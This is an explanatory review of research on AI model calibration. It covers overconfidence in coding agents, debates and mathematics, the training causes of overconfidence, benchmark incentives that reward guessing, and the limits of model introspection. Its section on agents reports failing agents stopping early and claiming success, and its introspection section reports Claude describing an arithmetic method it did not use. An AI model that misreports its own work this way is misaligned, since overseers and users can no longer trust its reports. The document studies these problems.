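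The researchers tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on the problems they would solve. Later their confidence also rose gradually on the problems they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. An agent with this pattern becomes less likely to ask for help the longer it spends on a failing attempt.

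Several Sonnet models were much better at telling success from failure when they reviewed their finished work. Most of the OpenAI models improved step by step. Overall, only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. A fresh copy of the same model, rather than the agent that did the work, estimated the agent's success. Before the work, the copy could read the problem and the existing code but could not run anything. After the work, another copy could also read the finished changes, known as a patch.

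| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly certain it would succeed on almost every problem, so its estimates were of little use for telling easy problems from hard ones. Across all three models and every method of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

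All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures without seeing the patch, even though seeing it should make the judgment easier. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the problem. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to find. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a reasonable-looking patch, but the patch failed.

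These differences are not statistically significant. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Each model solved only 22 to 35 problems, which is enough to show that the models are very overconfident but not to measure discrimination precisely.

The study is also a limited test of self-assessment because a fresh copy of the model judged the finished patch. That copy had not gone through the agent's failed attempts, so it was closer to a colleague reviewing the work. Models tend to prefer their own answers, and Kaddour and colleagues checked whether this could explain the high estimates. On 25 problems, GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches, so a preference for their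 own work can't be the main cause.

### Falling confidence midway

Other copies read the record of the agent's work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and their confidence fell as the work progressed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT-5.2 Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%.

Confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones. A supervisor who stopped the agent when confidence fell would therefore have stopped some attempts that were going to succeed. GPT's calibration error was lowest at the 75% mark, but its AUROC was still only 0.53. Its estimates had moved closer to its low success rate without distinguishing which attempts would succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its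 AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Estimates that agents make midway through a task can be uninformative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 646 difficult web research questions, with eight attempts at each. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of that confidence was no more than 0.60 halfway through, but reached 0.85 at the end.

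The agents often abandoned one line of search for another. On one benchmark, they did so in 87% of attempts, with an average of 8.5 switches per attempt. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its early confidence estimates, which were for lines of search it later abandoned, fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. Its confidence then jumped to 85% when a new combination of clues led to the right person.

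The AUROC of 0.85 is far above what Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. This may be because a research agent can check a candidate answer against each clue, while a patch that looks correct may still have faults that only hidden tests expose. Having the full record of their own attempts may also have helped the research agents judge them. Neither study tested these explanations.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones and its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. An agent trained to predict its final result could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Knowing which tasks are hard helps an agent decide whether to start, but is less help in deciding whether to abandon an attempt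 and try again.

### Asking the judge to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to search a finished patch for bugs and other problems before estimating its chance of success. One patch that failed had added a field to a list. The model gave it an 85% chance under the original prompt. Under the new prompt, the model found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and lowered the estimate to 25%.

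This prompt lowered the average estimates to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. Calibration error also fell for all three models, with GPT's falling from 0.42 to 0.30. The review took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents per problem instead of 23.

When most attempts fail, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration without adding any information about which attempts succeed. To check whether the estimates had only shifted in this way, the researchers compared how far they fell on successful and failed attempts.

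| Model | Fall on successful attempts | Fall on failed attempts | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all the estimates about equally. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve to convert raw scores into probabilities, worked much better than the prompt and reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01. However, the correction can achieve this by giving nearly every attempt the average success rate, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

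For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed attempts than on successful ones, so the search for bugs may have added information. But the difference was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

### Confidence in a debate

Counterarguments are another kind of evidence that should affect a model's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%.

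The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 73% after the opening speeches and rose to 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of 75% or more. Confidence also rose when a model debated a copy of itself, from 64% to 75%, although the prompt said the opponent was equally capable. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average began at 50% and still rose to 57%.

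American college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65%, but their estimates varied much more. Prompting the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the increase to 3 points.

Part of the rise in confidence may come from timing, because a model made each estimate after writing its latest speech but before seeing the opponent's, when it had just read the best case for its own side. A well-calibrated debater would allow for this. The study also had no reliable way to decide who won, since AI judges disagreed with one another and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The results show that average confidence was too high, but not how well any model could tell a winning debate from a losing one.

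### Results from newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of the models in these studies. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) repeated the test of advance predictions with longer tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Each model attempted each task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its chance of success than a single attempt.

All three models were overconfident. On an easier benchmark, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. The models lowered their estimates on a harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

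The gap between predicted and actual success was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

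The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Some high estimates were wrong because the model had found a promising way to simplify a problem but then couldn't finish the proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance, but was left with inequalities it couldn't prove.

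Selection probably accounts for part of the 52-point gap. If a model's estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others, the problems it rates highest will include many overestimates, even if its estimates are right on average. The gap therefore does not show how the model would judge conjectures someone else chose. Nine successes are also too few to measure precisely how well the model ranks problems.

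Agents also report success on work that has failed. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models on software projects with 5 to 15 steps, where each step builds on the agent's earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the same behavior in business software, where poor business decisions, unlike faulty code, usually didn't produce an error message. Neither study collected probability estimates, so their results can't be used to calculate calibration error.

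### Evidence of underconfidence

Recent models can overestimate or underestimate how well they did on a long task. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild software without its source code and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, and sometimes guessed above 90% when the true score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5, however, usually guessed more than 10 points too low.

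This reversal may be the hard-easy effect rather than better self-assessment. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 65% on the tests and Claude Opus 5 averaged 97%, so a guess of 85% would be too high for Opus 4.8 and too low for Opus 5. On one especially difficult program, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

The agents also usually overestimated how long tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and finished in 17.5. Claude Opus 4.8 looked much more accurate, with a prediction of 99 minutes and an actual time of 85, but both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 happened to work for about that long.

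Single-answer tests also give evidence of underconfidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to identify who wrote each of three answers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as confident, at 64%, but was right only 63% of the time, so the difference in their calibration came almost entirely from accuracy. Both were much less confident than GPT-4o, which was right 25% of the time with 86% confidence.

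*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports underconfidence that the hard-easy effect is less likely to explain, because the task was hard. Models had to name the author of a text, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5% of the time, with an average confidence of 43%. The Claude models were underconfident on the same texts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in fewer than one in 200 answers.

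## Why training makes networks overconfident

Training can make a network more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, which give each possible label a probability. In 2005, neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on simple two-way decisions. Guo and colleagues later compared a 5-layer network designed in the 1990s with a 110-layer network on small photographs from 100 classes. The older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

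### Fitting the training images too well

Most classifiers learn by minimizing the log loss. For one image, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data a network minimizes its average loss by giving the true probabilities.

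Because training sets are limited, a large network can learn to classify almost every training image correctly. After that, its accuracy on those images can hardly improve, but the loss still falls as its confidence rises. Training raises confidence by increasing the scores that go into the softmax, which pushes the top probability toward 100% without changing which label ranks first. The training set has almost no mistakes left to penalize the extra confidence. On new images, the network makes more mistakes, but its scores are still large, so it is nearly certain of its wrong labels as well as its right ones.

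Guo and colleagues found that late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept training. Calibration error was higher in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the connection weights small. Adding more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. The researchers did not claim to have proved what caused the miscalibration. But dividing all the scores by a single number, a correction called temperature scaling, often removed most of the calibration error, as one would expect if the scores were too large.

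However, larger networks are not always worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest were highly accurate and well calibrated, including Vision Transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. Within most families, though, larger models had somewhat higher calibration errors after temperature scaling had removed average over- or underconfidence. Longer training also made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits Guo and colleagues' explanation.

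Model size and training data could not fully explain the differences between model families. For one model, the calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the number of training images increased from 1.3 million to 300 million. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture matters a great deal, though they did not isolate which part of it. On images unlike the training set, such as blurred ones, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

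### Inputs far from the training data

A classifier should assign low confidence to an input that resembles nothing in its training set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network, the ReLU network, assigns high confidence to such inputs. The ReLU function in its units turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

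Suppose someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Eventually no more units switch on or off, and the score for each class k becomes:

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

Here v and a are fixed numbers for each class. Unless two classes have identical v, their scores move apart in proportion to α for almost every x. As the gap grows, the softmax probability of the higher-scoring class approaches 100%. With two classes whose scores differ by α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the scores by a constant only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

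The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't apply directly to images, although Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on some images of noise. Training the network to be unsure about such images reduced the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) contains a proof that adding an output class can prevent high confidence far from the training data, because the extra class takes over the probability there. Language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so their inputs can't grow without limit either, and their overconfidence needs another explanation.

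### Why text prediction tends to give calibrated probabilities

Pretraining a language model also minimizes a log loss, in this case on the next token, yet base models are usually well calibrated. One likely reason is that there is so much pretraining text that models train on most of it only once or a few times, whereas Guo and colleagues' network trained on the same images hundreds of times. Base models therefore have far less opportunity to lower their loss by becoming certain about memorized examples.

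Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why calibration can extend from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer a 70% probability on a large group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, its average loss is:

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

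Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, so it should make this easy improvement. A base model that has no easy improvements left is therefore calibrated.

The improvement is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Without that estimate, it has no basis for choosing which words to make less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind are left. They only partly proved that training finds these improvements, so they also tested the theory.

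Researchers asked models each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, including the smallest, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

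Base models that wrote out their reasoning on math problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached a different answer. This is consistent with the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

### Why a calibrated base model still makes false statements

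A base model can be calibrated and still write falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can spread its probability over all 365 dates, but the software still picks one, and the reader sees only that date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also proved that a calibrated base model must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. The proof links writing a valid statement to the easier task of recognizing one. We can use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. The test set for this classifier is half valid statements from the training distribution and half plausible errors chosen at random.

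The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|. So if the classifier accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model must produce those errors at least a tenth of the time.

The classifier can also reject valid statements. If it rejects a tenth of the valid text, a calibrated model places about a tenth of its own probability on statements below the cut-off. Valid statements can take up only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, since there are |V| of them and each has no more than 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors. Putting both kinds of mistake together gives:

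$$\text{error rate}\;\geq\;2\times(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test counts for only half of the misclassification rate. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to statements above 1/|E|.

For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones. The misclassification rate is close to one half, so the error rate is close to 100%, as expected for a guess among 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how common such missing facts are, because a large share suggests that many others never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays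 wrong. This estimate applies to arbitrary facts, which the model can't work out from a pattern.

The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, though it predicts text poorly and so is badly calibrated in this sense. Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when its probability is spread over many answers, but it has often made the probabilities less reliable.

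### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterward. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the same change in six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

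Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The researchers also gave these models the plain prompt they used for the base models, to separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

| Model | Right, base | Right, post-trained in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
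|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised the average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it further to 0.22. Gemma 3 4B had an error of 0.42 and got 42% of the questions wrong, so its calibration was about as poor as if it had given every answer 100% confidence. The increase in error varied widely between models and was small for Llama 3.1 70B.

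Both before and after post-training, the models' confidence estimates were worse when they wrote a percentage than when the estimate came from P(True), the probability they gave the word "true". In this comparison, each model judged all four options separately. Written percentages had an average error of 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in chat format, compared with 0.10 and 0.29 for P(True). Base models are therefore well calibrated mainly in their output probabilities, and they don't reliably put that calibration into words.

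These comparisons treat post-training as a single step, although it usually combines several methods. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of these methods by comparing the base model of Mistral 7B with two further-trained versions. The first had learned from example answers by minimizing the log loss, and it was still fairly well calibrated. The second had then gone through direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and it was badly miscalibrated. This result fits their theory, because direct preference optimization doesn't use a proper scoring rule. However, the comparison covers only one family of models. The theory also doesn't rule out calibration without a proper scoring rule, though it gives no reason to expect it.

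### Rewards that ignore doubt

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If it chooses A with probability x, its average reward is:

$$0.6x+0.4(1-x)=0.4+0.2x$$

The reward is highest at x = 1, where the model answers A every time, with an output probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Under the log loss, the best value is x = 0.6. The reward has turned a calibrated probability into one that is 40 points too high, but it has also raised accuracy, because a model that picks A 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time.

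Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Unless training also rewards variety, a model earns the most reward on a question by putting all the probability on correct responses, because any probability on a wrong response lowers the reward. They conclude that the best strategy is to put all the probability on one correct response, which is slightly too strong, since dividing it among several correct responses earns just as much. The model learns to be certain on training problems, and it remains certain on new problems that it gets wrong.

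They then trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with this kind of reward and tested it on a high school competition. Its average confidence, calculated from output probabilities, rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

The same reward has no effect on a written statement of confidence. "60% sure" and "certain" earn the same points, so the model has no incentive to report doubt or to exaggerate. Training on human feedback can create an incentive to exaggerate. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings and sets the rewards. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work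 in which reward models gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were right.

Models with more reinforcement learning don't always state their confidence less accurately. On the life expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, the reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat models. This doesn't contradict the result of Ma and colleagues, who measured output probabilities, because the reasoning models wrote their confidence as a number after a chain of reasoning. Developers can also include calibration in the reward, although this can make the model's answers somewhat less accurate.

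### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know" and deduct none for errors. An answer with a probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining earns nothing, so declining is never the better choice, however unsure the model is. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

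"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One always admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher when a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", as was the case for nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its guidelines may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

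According to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked above a small GPT-5 model on accuracy in a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini rarely declined to answer, and it gave wrong answers 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer mistakes.

It is harder to establish whether benchmarks cause overconfidence. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use benchmark scores to choose between versions. Both are plausible, and right-or-wrong rewards in training create the same incentive directly, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes. But surveying how benchmarks score "I don't know" doesn't show how much overconfidence comes from developers pursuing high scores.

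### A penalty for wrong answers

The solution that Kalai and colleagues propose is the scoring rule described earlier, in which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points at a stated confidence threshold t and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives:

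$$p(1-t)-(1-p)t>0$$

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0 carries no penalty, as in ordinary scoring, while a threshold of 0.9 deducts 9 points for each wrong answer.

Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because the best policy for when to answer depends on it. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one can depend on a penalty that the instructions left out. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check a model's confidence without asking for percentages. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 0.75 but declines it at 0.9, it is behaving as if its chance of being right were between those values.

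Kalai and his co-authors also want to change the established benchmarks, since special hallucination tests have little influence on rankings. *Nature* published a revised version of their paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In it, they call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and recommend making open-rubric versions of existing tests.

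One worry is that models would decline to answer too often. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's models, said on the podcast *Mixture of Experts* that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful. The scoring rule already discourages this, because such a model scores zero and any model that answers only above the threshold does better. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, raised a separate concern that penalizing "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining might have unwanted side effects.

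The commercial objection is more serious. Greenbot's *OpenAI’s hallucination fix could make ChatGPT less useful for users* reports the concern that people might abandon a chatbot that often admits ignorance, and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. If users reward confident answers, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to give them. Penalizing wrong answers also can't give a model information it lacks. A model that is 95% confident in its wrong answers will still give them at a confidence threshold of 0.9 and lose 9 points each time, unless its developers retrain it because of the poor score.

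Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience and RadLE 2.0, deduct points for errors, but Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to established tests. Models also still guess without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

When a chat model judges an answer, the answer usually already appears in the conversation as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this raises the model's confidence. They showed six models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this twice for each option, once with the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and once with it in the user's turn.

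Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, whichever way the models were asked. The difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The size of the difference varied widely between models. For written percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points respectively. The open-weight models also showed it on math problems and on questions without listed options.

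Chatbots' tendency to agree too readily with their users would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since it would have answered differently if it had not been confident. That inference was mistaken on the multiple-choice test, because the researchers had inserted the answers themselves, including three wrong ones for every right one. The position of the answer may not explain the whole difference, because when the researchers asked for percentages, they referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

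The finding suggests that overconfidence can be reduced without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. This reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. Part of the improvement comes from the test's design. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a calibrated model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, the totals were between 198% and 315%, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error.

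With the answers in the user's turn, the totals were still between 135% and 243%, so ownership explains only part of the overconfidence. The coding agent results in the previous section also support this, since GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro overestimated each other's patches too.

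## Why a network has limited access to its own states

A model that is overconfident in its answers might correct itself if it could inspect the computation that produced them. A language model's architecture allows only partial inspection, and training rarely rewards the model for doing it well.

### What the architecture allows

The only input to a language model is a sequence of tokens. The parameters determine how the network processes that input, but they are not part of it. If a model's output correctly states how many parameters it has, the number came from its training text or its prompt.

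The layers also run in a fixed order. In a model with 32 layers, layer 20 can use the output of layers 1 to 19 but not of layers 21 to 32. The scores for the next token exist only after the last layer. As Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model therefore has no direct access to its output probabilities while it is choosing a token. But an earlier layer may hold a signal that correlates with those probabilities, and later layers could use it.

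At the next token, each layer can also read results stored at earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Layer 21 and above can read what layer 20 computed at an earlier token, but layer 20 and those below it cannot. The final scores are not stored this way. If a model writes "Paris" with a probability of 60%, it receives the same token at the next step as it would have if the probability had been 99%. It may be able to estimate the probability from the stored results, but only if it has learned how.

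The stored results depend entirely on the parameters and the text so far, so the network carries nothing else from one turn of a conversation to the next. Comșa and Shanahan note that any model could take over another model's conversation and act as if it had been there all along. This allowed Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to insert answers that a model had never given and raise its confidence in them.

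All of this follows from the design, but it shows only which information a layer could use. Experiments are needed to find out whether models learn to use that information and put it into words.

### What training teaches a model to say about itself

Internet text contains many descriptions of how people think, and a model trained to predict that text learns to produce similar descriptions. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They conclude that the report was most likely mimicry of human self-reports, although parts of it might loosely match real processing. For example, "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could correspond to activations that represent those characteristics.

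Post-training does little to correct this, because a human rater can judge whether an explanation sounds plausible but not whether it matches the model's activations. The evidence for this argument about incentives is indirect. Two of the studies below found that models report on themselves more accurately after researchers train them on correct reports.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers compared a model's explanation of a calculation with the calculation itself. They traced how activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku affected one another while the model added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate is in the nineties, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer,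 it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The experiment shows that the model's explanation doesn't match its method, but doesn't test this account of the cause. Other models also do arithmetic in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by a method resembling the movement of a clock's hands.

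Explanations can also be accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its activations showed the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so it could have missed a real calculation of the cosine. The addition result is stronger evidence of an inaccurate explanation, because the researchers found that Claude used a different method from the one it described.

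### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about how closely a report must be tied to an internal state to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require that the report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state it describes. In the elephant poem example, the model's story about reading aloud doesn't qualify because nothing suggests that the model's internal processes caused it.

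Their example of a report that qualifies is one about sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before applying the softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. The division happens after the network's last layer, so the network never receives T and can only infer it from the resulting text.

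Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Both reports meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They chose these exchanges as illustrations and did not measure how often such reports are right.

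In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but few people would call that introspection. On their stricter definition, a system introspects when it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. Gemini's reports about its sampling temperature don't show privileged access, because anyone who reads the sentence can make the same guess.

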